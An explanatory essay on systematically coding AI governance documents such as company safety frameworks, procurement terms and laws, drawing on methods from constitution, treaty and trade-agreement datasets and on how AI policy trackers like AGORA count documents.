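# Measuring AI governance commitments by systematically coding policy and contract text

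## What coding a governance document involves

Content analysis is a research method for turning texts into data. The researcher asks the same set of written questions of every text in a collection and records the answers in a form that others can count, compare and check. Hall (2023), in *Coding Case Law for Public Health Law Evaluation*, credits the method to sociologists and political scientists and notes that it also works on images and audio. Brook, in *Politics of coding*, traces it to a dispute in Sweden over whether a collection of hymns threatened the authority of the state church, in which scholars on both sides recorded the religious symbols in the hymns. American researchers later applied the method to newspapers and Nazi propaganda. In 1952 Bernard Berelson gave its best-known definition, describing it as the "objective, systematic and quantitative description of the manifest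 content of communication."

Manifest content is what a reader can observe on the surface of a text, such as a date, a named actor or the size of a fine. Later researchers extended the method to latent content, the underlying meaning that a reader has to infer, and coding it requires more judgment.

AI governance is the rules, promises and institutions through which companies and governments try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it consists of documents. To compare these documents, researchers can code them, which means assigning each document, or part of one, a value for each predefined question.

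### Questions, codebook, coders, table

A coding question should have a short answer that the coder can point to in the text. *Coding the Law* (2022), a set of training slides from Temple University's Center for Public Health Law Research, uses distracted driving as its example. The question is which behaviors a state restricts for drivers, and the permitted answers are handheld messaging, handheld calling, hands-free messaging and hands-free calling. For Alaska, the coder finds the statute's passage on reading or typing a text message while driving and records "handheld electronic messaging."

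It is easy to write a question that coders will interpret differently. Anderson, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Statutory Law and Regulations for Empirical Research*, give the example of asking whether a ban on "wireless telephones" covers a driver who talks over the internet through a headset plugged into a laptop. One coder could reasonably say no because a computer is not a telephone, and another could reasonably say yes because any device that carries a voice is one. Anderson and colleagues advise researchers to break such questions into smaller ones, each about a single attribute and most of them answerable with yes or no. They also recommend a "not sure" code, especially early on, because the team can use frequent "not sure" answers to find instructions that need rewriting.

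The questions go into a codebook, together with the permitted answers, the definitions and the decision rules that coders follow. A small error in the codebook can cause people to seriously misinterpret the data. For example, AGORA, a collection of AI laws, regulations and standards, has a column called "Primarily applies to the public sector." The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the dataset defines TRUE in that column to mean that a document mainly governs the private sector or civil society, so anyone who relied on the column's name alone would take every answer to mean its opposite.

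Researchers must also choose a coding unit, the stretch of text that receives a code. It can be a whole document, a section or a single provision (a part of a document that creates, limits or describes one duty, power or prohibition). The AGORA team usually divides a document into segments, often along its existing sections, and decides which of 77 thematic tags apply to each one. Anderson and colleagues more often use a rule that applies to some group of people or organizations as their unit, even when its parts are spread across several statutes.

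Anderson and colleagues want two researchers to collect and code the laws independently, so that comparing their answers exposes both careless errors and vague instructions. Later, a third person who knows nothing of the project recodes a random sample. Intercoder reliability is how consistently coders working this way assign the same codes to the same text, and researchers have several statistics for measuring it. In AGORA, one annotator tags the document, and a second, the "validator," reviews it in full and discusses any disagreements with the first. This should catch mistakes, but it does not provide a second independent reading, because the validator starts from the first annotator's answers.

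Coding produces a table with one row per unit and one column per question. A dataset on the driving laws of the American states and the District of Columbia, for instance, has 51 rows if it covers a single date. If it follows the laws over time, every amendment adds a row. The maximum fine for using a mobile phone while driving in New York was $100 until October 2013 and $150 after that, and the Temple slides instruct coders to keep both records.

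### Company policies, purchasing terms and laws

We consider three kinds of AI governance text, which differ in who writes them and whom they bind. A company writes its own safety policy, which binds only that company, and only as far as it holds itself to the policy. The most prominent examples are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes how it identifies and limits severe risks from its most capable AI models. Government bodies that buy AI products write purchasing terms, which bind the supplier that signs the contract and, on some points, the buyer. Legislatures and regulators write laws and regulations, which bind everyone within their scope, whether private developers or government agencies.

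Some governance documents are neither contracts nor statutes. In 2023, for example, the White House announced eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust that it had secured from AI companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that such voluntary measures carry no penalties for noncompliance. The words "will publish a report" therefore mean something different in a company's policy than in a statute backed by a fine, so a codebook covering both needs a column for the type of text.

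### One sentence, coded

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that it describes as voluntary. Section 3.1 of version 3.4 contains the sentence "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A Risk Report is a public document in which the company explains the dangers of its models and why it continues to develop and deploy them. The quoted sentence is a commitment, which is a statement that an identified actor will or will not do something, whether or not the statement is legally binding.

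Suppose the codebook has four questions: who must act, what they must do, when, and with what consequence if they fail. With the single sentence as the coding unit, the coder produces this row:

| Document | Version and date | Section | Who | What | When | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 3.1 | Anthropic | Publish a Risk Report | Every 3 to 6 months | None stated |

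Even this row required some decisions. Replacing "We" with "Anthropic" is safe enough, but a codebook should still tell coders to replace pronouns with names. The row records "Every 3 to 6 months" in one cell. A researcher who wants to compare reporting intervals across companies would do better with two numeric columns, for the shortest and longest intervals, because text can't be averaged.

"None stated" in the last cell means that the coder looked for a consequence in the sentence and found none. An empty cell could mean the same thing, or that the coder skipped the question, or that the question did not apply. Researchers therefore give a confirmed absence its own code.

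That finding is open to question because Section 4 of the same policy sets up a process for staff to report possible noncompliance. If a report proves well founded, Anthropic promises to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action," and the board receives quarterly updates on such reports. The company also promises to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. A coder whose unit is the whole document would take all this into account and might enter "internal corrective action" in the last column.

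Both coders are correct under the rules they followed, and respectable projects differ on which rules to use. AGORA's annotators tag each segment on its own, ignoring cross-references and definitions elsewhere in the document. Under Anderson and colleagues' rules, a coder who reads a statute that bans texting while driving and labels it a misdemeanor must also read the statute that sets the fine for misdemeanors. Across many company policies, the choice of rules could greatly change the share of commitments coded "without consequences", even if no company changed its wording. Readers of such a figure should first check which coding unit was used.

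### A list, a dataset and a score

People tend to call any maintained public resource on AI policy a "tracker", but these resources support very different claims.

The simplest record of governance documents is a list giving each one's title, issuer, date and perhaps a link. Anthropic (2026), for example, lists the dated versions of its policy on a web page. Such a list shows that a text exists and when it took effect, but not what the text requires. A rising count of AI laws, for instance, can consist largely of bills that set up study committees.

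A coded dataset adds information about each document's content to a list of documents. AGORA combines the two in one file, where the columns for name, issuing authority and date make up the list, and the true-or-false columns for 77 tags describe the content. Researchers can use the tags to count the documents that include fines or those that deal with the use of AI in healthcare. The tags don't measure how good or demanding a law is.

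A score involves a value judgment, because someone has decided which coded answers count as better and combined them into a number or a grade. Anderson and colleagues keep this step strictly separate from coding. A coder records that the fine is $100 in one state and $1,000 in another. Calling the first state weak and the second strong is a separate, conceptual decision, and so is deciding whether the larger fine is ten times as important. Two researchers can therefore agree on every fine but rank the states differently.

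Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments shows how such decisions affect a score. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies, making 480 judgments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators. Seven indicators came from the commitment on public reporting and only two from the one on third-party reporting of vulnerabilities. If all indicators count equally, public reporting has three and a half times the weight in the total because more phrases in the White House text could be turned into indicators. A different weighting might be no better, but it could change the companies' ranking even if all 480 judgments stayed the same. Wang and colleagues released the underlying information, so readers can test other weightings.

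### Wording, strength and conduct

Researchers use codes for three purposes, and each needs its own evidence. The first is to establish what a text says, as in the row above. The second is to grade how strong a promise is. For example, Anthropic writes that it "will publish" Risk Reports, but that it "will work toward a practice of" seeking comprehensive outside review of them. Both sentences have an actor and an action, but most readers would call the second weaker. Coders need rules for verbs, conditions and exceptions to record that difference consistently.

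The remaining use is to find out whether somebody kept the promise, which the text alone cannot show. Lawyers and political scientists distinguish what a text says the rule is (*de jure*) from what actors do (*de facto*). Anderson and colleagues give the example of cannabis possession, which can remain an offense in the statute while prosecutors in many cities decline to pursue it. A dataset that coded the statutes correctly would still mislead readers about the risk of prosecution.

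Company policies have the same gap, usually on a smaller scale. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of model evaluations three days after the end of the three-month interval in its policy. The new version of the policy lengthened the interval to six months. A coder comparing the two versions would correctly record that change but couldn't tell from them that the evaluations had been late.

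To check the Risk Report sentence, a coder collects publication dates. Anthropic issued its first Risk Report under version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered the release of another on 14 August, so the two were less than six months apart. Dates are easy to check, but many promises concern conduct inside a company, such as limits on which employees can reach a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Wang and colleagues relied on what companies had disclosed about themselves, so a zero in their table means that they didn't find sufficient public documentation and doesn't prove that a company broke its promise.

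### How coding differs from legal interpretation

For the Risk Report sentence, the coder records "every 3 to 6 months" and goes on to the next document. A lawyer advising on the same sentence would also have to interpret it. The lawyer would consider whether a report after only two months would breach the policy, or whether the lower figure just describes the usual pace. The policy permits redactions, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, so the lawyer would also ask how much the company can redact before the report no longer counts as published. Another question is whether anyone outside the company has standing to complain. The lawyer would argue from the rest of the document, its purpose and the surrounding law, and another competent lawyer might reach the opposite view.

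That restraint is deliberate. The Temple slides state the goal as to "read, observe, and record the law" rather than interpret it. According to Brook, a traditional legal study is credible because of the scholar's authority to pick the leading cases and draw the right principle from them, while a coding study is credible because somebody else can repeat its procedure. This contrast is slightly overstated. Anderson and colleagues concede that few observations about a law are possible without some prior legal judgment, and that those that need none, such as the number of words in a statute, are seldom worth having. In a coding project, that judgment goes into the codebook, where critics can find it and object to it.

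The drawback of coding is a shallower understanding of each text. Hall advises against content analysis for studies that need deep reflection on a single pivotal decision, because counting treats every case as roughly equal; *Roe v. Wade* would be one row among hundreds. Similarly, a table of AI laws with one row per document gives the same weight to a statute that governs a continent's AI market and a bill that died in committee.

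According to Hall, coding has a clear advantage in showing that something is missing. A lawyer can prove that a clause exists by quoting it, but to show that no company in a group has made a particular promise, someone has to search every policy in the same way and record each search.

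## How constitutions and treaties are coded

Political scientists and legal scholars have searched constitutions and treaties in this way and published their methods in detail. The Comparative Constitutions Project tries to record the formal characteristics of the written constitutions of most independent states since 1789. Its *Research Design* divides the work into three phases: listing every change to every constitution, obtaining the texts, and coding them.

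### From a chronology to a table

Before collecting any texts, the Comparative Constitutions Project had to decide what counts as a constitution and how to treat a country that has no single constitutional document. It then listed each country's constitutional events, which are the adoption, amendment, suspension or reinstatement of a constitution. *Characteristics of National Constitutions* distinguishes these events from a constitutional system, which is the period one constitution stays in force before it is replaced or suspended. The United States has had one system since 1789 but many events, because every amendment counts as an event. According to *CCP Data*, the current chronology of events is version 6.0, released in 2026 and updated through 2025.

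The chronology shows which texts should exist, so the team can work out what share of them is missing. It couldn't do this if it had started from the available documents. The team has found English texts for the vast majority of its listed events. Copyright prevents it from publishing most of them, but its public website, Constitute, has nearly all constitutions now in force. Outsiders can therefore check the coding of a current constitution much more easily than that of an old one.

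The Comparative Constitutions Project codes constitutions using a survey of more than 650 questions, described in its *Cataloging the Contents of Constitutions*. To write the survey, the team reviewed the few earlier data projects, read a large sample of constitutions, spent several months editing a draft and then asked an advisory board of constitutional scholars to criticize it. The questions cover the executive, legislature and courts, elections, amendment procedures, rights and duties, and narrower subjects such as the regulation of the military. Most questions offer a fixed list of answers, along with "other" and "not specified."

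Some questions offer answers that distinguish cases a plain yes or no would merge. On limits to child employment, for example, the coder can choose "yes," "no," "other" or "left explicitly to non-constitutional law." The last option separates a constitution that orders the legislature to deal with child labor from one that never mentions it, although neither sets a limit itself.

For every answer, coders must also cite the article or section it came from. They should use the comments box only to report a problem of interpretation or an answer missing from the list.

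The coders are undergraduates, graduate students and law students. Two of them code each constitutional event independently, and a reconciler, either a principal investigator or a senior research assistant, then reviews their answers. Custom software displays everything both coders entered and highlights the questions on which they differ. The reconciler makes the final decision. Where the coders agree, their answer normally stands. The reconciler also looks for errors, but a mistake both coders made is harder to spot because the software doesn't highlight it.

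Coders who are unsure how to read a provision can ask the principal investigators on a message board. The team keeps every exchange in a searchable archive and calls the resulting decisions "precedents." No codebook can cover every odd clause in two centuries of constitutions, and without the archive, two coders who came across the same one a year apart could get different instructions.

For small amendments, the software lets a coder import the answers for the earlier text and change only those the amendment affects. This saves a lot of work, but it makes the second reading less independent, as in AGORA's validation step, because an old error stays in the data unless somebody notices it.

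Each row of the finished dataset covers one country in one year. If a country amended its constitution twice in a year, the row reflects the text at the end of December. The team then repeats the answers for each later year until the constitution changes again. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Updated Characteristics of National Constitutions Data Now Available!* reports more than 13,000 country-years in the release that runs through 2020. That number overstates the amount of separate evidence, because a constitution that goes unchanged for fifty years contributes fifty identical rows.

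The current release of the coded data, version 5.0 (February 2025), covers more than 200 countries. The description of the coding procedure reports more than 650 questions, while the Comparative Constitutions Project's *Constitutional Analysis* refers to 330 features. The two figures probably count different things, since the survey includes open-ended questions and follow-ups that appear only after particular answers.

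The project is also moving toward software that assigns topics to every section of every constitution in force. Its researchers describe human coding as slow, costly and "inherently subjective," even with rigorous procedures. They used to attach a topic such as "judiciary" to the title of a whole article, which human readers understood, but the software needs each tagged segment to contain evidence of the topic. They are therefore moving the tags to individual segments.

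### Disagreement as a measurement

*On the Interpretability of Law* (Melton, Elkins and colleagues, 2013) used disagreement between coders as data, whereas most coding projects treat it as an error to remove. Many theories of how constitutions come to be enforced assume that the people living under one can agree on what it means, but there was little evidence on how far they do. The Comparative Constitutions Project happened to have such evidence, because two people had independently answered the same long list of questions about each constitution.

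LSE EUROPP's *Europe is home to some of the world's most incomprehensible national constitutions* (2013) explains why disagreement between coders can be used to measure a constitution's interpretability. If two coders answer a question differently, the text probably posed a problem of interpretation. The more such conflicts a constitution produces, the lower its interpretability.

A conflict can also arise because one coder was careless or inexperienced, or because the constitution comes from an unfamiliar time and place. Melton and colleagues therefore tested three groups of predictors: the context in which the constitution was written, features of the text, and characteristics of its interpreters. They found that constitutions differ in interpretability. To their surprise, the most important predictors were features of the text rather than contextual factors such as era, language or culture.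 Drafters therefore bear a good deal of responsibility for whether later readers can agree on what they wrote.

The LSE EUROPP article applies the measure to 25 European constitutions. It compares them using predictions from the statistical model, not raw counts of conflicts, so a country's position depends partly on how well the model separates the effect of the text from the effect of the coder.

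I would be cautious about reading the measure as clarity in a court's sense.

The coders were students working from English texts, so a clumsy translation could lower a constitution's score even if the original was clear. Two coders can also agree on a wrong reading. A constitution that omits a subject gives coders little to disagree about, so anyone who reuses the method has to avoid giving documents higher scores just for being short.

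### A random sample of treaties

Constitutions are few enough for a team to try to code them all, but treaties are not. Koremenos (2009), in *The Continent of International Law*, counted more than 50,000 agreements in the United Nations Treaty Series. Earlier researchers had mostly studied well-known treaties or the couple of hundred international organizations with a headquarters, but Koremenos drew a random sample.

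The collection suits sampling because states have a reason to be in it. The UN Charter obliges members to register their agreements, and a state can't invoke an unregistered agreement before any UN body. Koremenos took the lists under eight of the collection's roughly 300 subject terms and grouped them into four areas: economics, environment, human rights and security. She put each list into random order and checked the agreements against five exclusion rules:

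- She left out agreements that mainly arrange the negotiation of other agreements or name the host of a conference.
- An agreement needed at least two states as parties. Most of the exclusions were agreements between one state and an international organization.
- An agreement had to require, forbid or authorize behavior that someone could in principle observe.
- She dropped agreements that only carry out the terms of another agreement.
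- An extended agreement counted once, whereas a renegotiated one counted as new.

Under these rules, an "average agreement" in this research means an average across registered, reasonably specific treaties between states in four areas. The percentages therefore don't cover informal understandings between governments.

Coders trained for nine months, including two semester-long courses with Koremenos. At least two coders answered more than 500 questions about each agreement, covering topics such as membership, monitoring, dispute resolution, budgets and withdrawal. They relied on the text alone, since a search for what the negotiators "really meant" would never end. On average they disagreed on about 15 questions per agreement, or 4 percent of the quantitative ones, with a range from 2 to 15 percent. These rates are not corrected for matches that would occur by chance.

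Coders worked through one agreement at a time, which helps with ambiguous clauses because the coder knows the surrounding text, but a coder's standard can drift between the first treaty and the hundredth. For the precision variable, which requires judgment, Koremenos had a third coder go through the entire set and code only that variable.

She also wanted to explain why treaties differ. She theorizes that states choose provisions to fit their "cooperation problems," the obstacles that make a worthwhile agreement hard to reach or keep. If each side would gain by cheating, for example, the states should want an outside body to punish violations. If they only need to settle on a technical standard, nobody gains by departing from it afterward, so punishment clauses should be rare.

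Testing this requires coding both the problems states faced and the clauses they wrote, and one coding can bias the other. Someone who has just read an elaborate punishment clause may conclude that the states must have feared cheating, which would build the theory's prediction into the data. Koremenos therefore had one group code the clauses, while she and another group identified the problems from background research and the agreement's substantive goals. For a 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden on pollution in the Öresund, the strait between them, they recorded four problems: neither country could easily observe the other's discharges, nobody knew how much pollution the water could take, cities and industries would save money by cheating, and each country's waste harmed the other's fishing and recreation.

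Koremenos admits that these judgments are much less straightforward than coding clauses. She publishes the coding instrument, the glossary and selected written justifications in her *Data Files* so that other researchers can challenge particular decisions.

Koremenos published the full results in a book of the same title, *The Continent of International Law* (2016). About half of the sampled agreements provide for settling disputes, but the share is less than a third for environmental agreements and about twice that for human rights agreements. Just over half of all sampled agreements have some form of monitoring. International organizations have a formal role in monitoring 63 percent of disarmament agreements, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

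A state can exempt itself from part of a treaty by making a statement called a reservation when it joins. Thirty-two percent of human rights agreements had reservations when they entered into force, compared with 1 percent of economic agreements. A coder who read only the main text of a human rights treaty with reservations would overestimate what some of its members had accepted.

Most agreements also have a fixed duration, including more than 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. Koremenos argues that states facing an uncertain future use such clauses as insurance, and that some would not sign without them. Many scholars would instead take an end date as a sign of weak commitment, because they think states make promises credible by limiting their own future choices. The percentages are reliable because they come from double-coded text. Koremenos's explanation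 also depends on how cooperation problems were coded, which is easier to dispute.

### The depth of a trade agreement

Koremenos mostly reports provisions one by one. The Design of Trade Agreements (DESTA) project also combines them into a score. It covers preferential trade agreements, in which countries lower trade barriers for each other but not for everyone else. *The design of international trade agreements* (Dür, Baccini and Elsig, 2014) identified 733 such agreements signed between 1945 and 2009, only 356 of which were on the World Trade Organization's list.

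The team found full texts for 587 agreements and coded each for more than 100 items. Two coders worked independently, and a referee settled their differences. The project has continued since then. DESTA's *Project description* reports more than 710 coded agreements as of October 2020, and DESTA's *Downloads* lists version 2.3, from September 2025, as the current release.

Dür and colleagues define an agreement's "depth" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so they use an index of seven yes-or-no items worth one point each. An agreement earns the first point if it goes beyond partial tariff cuts and aims to remove nearly all tariffs. It earns another point for each of six further areas in which it has a substantive provision.

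Only substantive provisions count toward an agreement's depth score. A clause on national treatment, which obliges each country to treat the other's service providers like its own, adds a point, but a statement that the parties wish to open their services markets does not. *The Design of Trade Agreements (DESTA) Codebook* (Baccini, Dür and Elsig, 2020) has separate columns for the two, so the stated aim is still recorded in the data.

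Here is the calculation for an invented agreement:

| Item | What the agreement contains | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Full free trade area | Removal of nearly all tariffs | 1 |
| Services | A wish, in the preamble, to open services markets | 0 |
| Investments | National treatment for investors | 1 |
| Standards | A duty to recognize each other's product standards | 1 |
| Public procurement | No provision | 0 |
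| Competition | No provision | 0 |
| Intellectual property | A duty to protect patents and copyright | 1 |
| Depth | | 4 |

The real agreement between the United States and Israel, signed in 1985, also scores four, while the two agreements Venezuela signed with Paraguay and Uruguay in 2008 score zero. Agreements with the same score can differ in content, since there are 35 ways to get four points out of seven. If the negotiators of the invented agreement replaced the preamble's wish with a national treatment clause for services, its score would rise to five. Adding a modest substantive provision on competition instead would raise the score by the same amount, regardless of the economic importance of the two changes.

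Dür and colleagues tested whether the equal weights matter. They built a second measure from 48 variables, using a statistical model that treats the variables as signs of one underlying quantity and lets some count more than others. Its correlation with the simple index was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. A third measure, built with a different technique, correlated at only about 0.64 with each of the other two but led to the same substantive findings. The general pattern therefore seems robust across measures, but the exact position of a single agreement is less so.

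To test whether depth predicts anything outside the texts, they compared trade between pairs of countries under agreements above the median depth with trade under the rest. In their strictest comparison, which adjusts for each country's circumstances in each year, trade was 27 percent higher in the first five years after a deep agreement than it would have been without one. For shallow agreements, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. Between five and 15 years after signature, trade was 47 percent higher with deep agreements and 11 percent higher with shallow ones.

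This is good evidence that the index captures a real difference between agreements, but weaker evidence that the clauses themselves caused the trade. In the same comparison, country pairs that signed deep agreements already had 24 percent more trade in the five years before signing. Dür and colleagues attribute this to firms anticipating the agreement, but governments may also sign deep agreements with countries whose trade is growing anyway.

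Depth scores leave out the ways a country can escape its obligations. Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2014), in *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design*, note that deep agreements tend to be more flexible, so an agreement with a high depth score can also have generous exceptions. DESTA publishes separate indices for flexibility and for the strength of dispute settlement, and users can decide whether to combine them.

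Some of the codebook's rules also lose information. One variable records whether an agreement lets companies supply services without a local office. A zero means that the agreement either omits the matter or explicitly denies the right, and a user can't tell which. When the team merges an agreement with its later amendments, the presence of a provision takes precedence over its absence. This is reasonable if amendments mostly add provisions, but taken literally the rule would keep a clause that an amendment had deleted.

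Other researchers can reuse DESTA's collection of agreements to answer new questions. In *Codebook TAPED*, Burri and Vasquez (2025) drew on DESTA and similar databases to code agreements on 130 items covering digital trade, data and intellectual property. They found 149 with dedicated chapters on e-commerce or digital trade.

### What carries over to AI texts

Much of this procedure works for any governance document. A coder of AI policies can cite the section that supports each answer, and a team can keep an archive of its interpretive decisions. DESTA's distinction between an aim and a substantive provision applies to company policies, which contain many of both. Koremenos's separation of coders is useful for explaining why policies differ. If a researcher suspects that companies under more public pressure write stricter policies, the people who rate the pressure should not also code the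 policies.

The largest difference is that constitutions and treaties form a known population. A country's constitution is hard to overlook, and states have a legal reason to register their treaties. Companies have no comparable register for all their safety promises, which can appear in a formal framework, a blog post or a technical report. If a researcher can't find a company's policy, the company may have none, keep it internal or have published it under an unexpected title. AI statutes are closer to constitutions in this respect, because legislatures publish them with official dates.

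Company policies are also easier to change, because a company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, whereas a treaty party usually needs the others' consent to amend the text. Anthropic's policy went from version 3 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July. A table with one row per year, like that of the Comparative Constitutions Project, would leave out most of those versions. DESTA's rule for merging amendments would be worse, because it could leave withdrawn promises in the data. Each version of a company policy therefore needs its own row and complete set of answers.

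AI governance documents also vary more in genre than constitutions do. Nearly every constitution deals with a legislature, an executive and courts, so the lack of a provision on how judges are chosen is informative. AI governance documents have no common set of topics like this. A question about which dangerous capabilities would make a developer pause training makes sense for a frontier safety framework but not for a city's terms for buying a chatbot. If coders enter "no" for the city's terms, the city will appear to have neglected something it was never responsible for. The codebook needs a "not applicable" answer or a separate set of questions for each genre.

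AI governance commitments also come from a small number of organizations. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments covered 16 companies, so a single company moved any percentage by more than six points. In a set of 587 trade agreements, one agreement moves it by less than 0.2 points. There is little reason to sample randomly when a team can read every document, and 16 cases are too few to reliably estimate a statistical model with a dozen predictors. Coding every past version of each policy adds rows to the dataset but few independent cases, as does coding one constitution for each of fifty years in which it didn't change.

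Finally, states negotiate treaties with each other, and Koremenos infers that they care about a clause partly because they spent time and effort negotiating it with governments that wanted something else. A company can write its safety policy and later remove clauses without anyone else's agreement, so strict wording takes less effort to adopt and is weaker evidence of what the company intends to do. Government contracts for AI are closer to treaties because they have two parties, but when one side simply signs the other's standard terms, the text mainly reflects the preferences of the side that wrote it.

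## Which documents AI policy trackers include

Anyone counting AI laws first has to decide which documents to include and how much text counts as one document. These decisions can change the total severalfold. Unlike constitutions, AI laws are hard to recognize by their titles. A statute on airport operations can include a section on AI, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 can apply to hiring software.

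### AGORA's scope test

AGORA's team has published unusually detailed rules for deciding which documents to include. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) runs the collection through its Emerging Technology Observatory, and a team at Purdue University has worked on it from the start. Groups from MIT and Carnegie Mellon have since joined, according to the observatory's *Announcing Expanded AGORA Collaboration*.

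AGORA includes only laws, standards and other governance documents that deal with AI "directly and substantively," whether they concern how people build the technology or how they use it. Both adverbs leave room for judgment, and *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, gives rules for applying them. A document doesn't address AI substantively if it only mentions the subject in passing, in explanatory text or in the "findings of Congress" that introduce many American bills. A law on algorithmic decisions, self-driving cars or synthetic media can qualify even if it never uses the phrase "artificial intelligence."

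The word "directly" generally excludes laws that predate modern machine learning, however much they affect AI. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, securities regulation and the general law of negligence are therefore out of scope, but a federal guidance document that applies the Civil Rights Act to discriminatory AI is in scope. The team excludes older laws because nobody can draw a clear boundary around all the ones that might affect AI.

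The rule makes the collection manageable, but a sector that general law regulates heavily can look neglected in research that builds on AGORA. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), for example, uses a classification in which MIT's AI Risk Initiative scored how extensively more than 1,000 AGORA documents cover each of 14 economic sectors. A low score for finance would mean that few AI-specific documents discuss finance. Banks' use of AI could still be supervised under general banking law, which is not in the data.

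A single screener decides whether a document is in scope and is encouraged to consult colleagues on difficult cases. The team checks its tags more thoroughly, using a second reader. Wrongful rejections are also harder for users to spot than wrong tags, because rejected documents do not appear in the dataset. Arnold and colleagues hoped to introduce double screening if they had the capacity.

### Packages, segments and tags

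Some laws deal mostly with other subjects but contain several unrelated passages on AI. AGORA's team calls these laws "packages" and treats each distinct AI-related part as a separate document. The usual example is the National Defense Authorization Act, the long annual law that authorizes American defense spending. A document in AGORA can therefore be a whole statute or a single section of one.

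Annotators then work through the 77 tags, which fall into five domains. Arnold and colleagues give an example of qualifying text for each:

| Domain | Example of a tag | Text that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors governed | Bias | A ban on hiring tools that have had no bias audit in the past year |
| Harms addressed | Harm to physical health or safety | A requirement to evaluate adverse events when testing a medical device |
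| Governance strategies | Evaluation | An order to the Secretary of Defense to set performance objectives and metrics |
| Incentives for compliance | Access to business opportunities | A target share of AI procurement contracts for certified enterprises |
| Application domains addressed | Transportation | An order to assess unmanned vessels for Coast Guard missions |

A risk factor is a property of the AI system, and a harm is a possible result of that property. If a lender's software is biased, the bias is the risk factor and the applicant's financial loss is the harm. Annotators consider only what the operative text (text with practical effect) states or clearly implies.

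The codebook's Evaluation tag covers "requiring, encouraging, etc." the systematic evaluation of AI systems, so a statute that requires developers to test their models can get the same tag as a strategy that recommends testing.

In the original release, the tags applied to whole documents. The median document had eight tags, but one had 43, and users couldn't easily tell which passage justified which tag. The team now tags most documents segment by segment, which solves that problem. Longer documents will still tend to have more tags because they contain more text that could qualify for one.

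According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, people assign the tags and revise summaries drafted by a language model. Annotators can search an archive of earlier questions and answers, much like the "precedents" of the Comparative Constitutions Project. When Arnold and colleagues had separate pairs of annotators tag the same 21 documents, agreement was generally substantial but varied by tag.

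### What AGORA has collected so far

In July 2024, AGORA had 168 fully annotated documents, 140 of which were all or part of a US federal law or regulation. By June 2026, it had more than 1,000 documents (Emerging Technology Observatory, *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs*, 2026). The team updates the downloadable dataset monthly.

The tracker aims to include all federal laws and regulations within its scope that the US government has proposed or enacted since 2020, with a delay of no more than a few months. It collects documents from US states and other countries as opportunities arise. The large share of American documents therefore reflects where the team has looked, and comparing the number of documents from the United States and Japan would reveal little about either country.

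The date a document enters AGORA can also mislead readers about when it was issued. The 67 documents that the team added in the four months before its June 2026 update included a Ghanaian strategy from October 2023 and an Arkansas law from April 2025. A chart of AGORA's growth would therefore largely show how quickly annotators added documents. State coverage is improving. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA* begins a series on individual states with Utah, and each article in the series links to all the AI-related laws the state has enacted since 2020.

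AGORA's documentation lists major corporate commitments among the next priorities for expansion. For now, AGORA is mainly useful for studying governments, and researchers who want to compare frontier safety frameworks will need to collect them separately.

### Three counts of the same Congress

Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. AGORA has 147 documents from those laws, 111 from defense authorization acts and 36 from 19 other laws. Congress passes one defense authorization act a year, so the 147 documents come from about two dozen laws.

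Both numbers are correct, but they count different things, and that difference is easily lost in retelling. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025) refers to "147 AI-related laws enacted by Congress" when introducing the second part of the same analysis. Anyone who takes that phrase literally will overestimate the number of laws about sixfold.

A search of bill titles gives a much lower figure. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) scanned the official records of 82,967 bills from the 114th Congress (convened in 2015) through the 119th. Only 558 had titles that matched its AI search, and 14 of those became law.

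| Result | Period | What had to concern AI | What counts as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2015 onward | The bill's title | A bill that became law |
| About 24 | January 2020 to March 2025 | Some operative part of the law | A law |
| 147 | January 2020 to March 2025 | The document itself | A law, or one AI-related part of a law |

The title search found the fewest laws even though it covered the longest period, because it left out laws such as defense authorization acts, which don't mention AI in their titles. A title search takes little work and anyone can repeat it, but it misses most of what Congress has written about AI.

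The choice of figure also affects the political conclusion. If the count is 14 laws, Congress seems to have done almost nothing about AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory concludes from its 147 documents that, contrary to conventional wisdom, Congress has enacted many AI-related laws and provisions. That is fair if provisions are counted, but many of them are narrow. One of the 147 documents requires the Defense Department's chief AI officer to design a pilot program for managing aerial refueling.

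### Why other trackers reach different totals

Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on trends in AI, is a common source for the number of AI laws worldwide, but its method changed between the last two editions. The 2025 edition covered 116 countries and territories and counted every national law with "artificial intelligence" in its title or text, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024*. The newer edition's data come from a project called Digital Policy Alert and cover only the Group of Twenty (G20), according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026). The search now includes terms such as "machine learning," and analysts combine it with AI-based analysis of the texts and manual checks.

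Restricting the count to the G20 should lower it, and adding search terms should raise it. A researcher who combined the two editions' figures into one series couldn't tell how much of any jump came from legislative activity and how much from these changes in method. Both editions count a defense authorization act once, however many AI provisions it contains.

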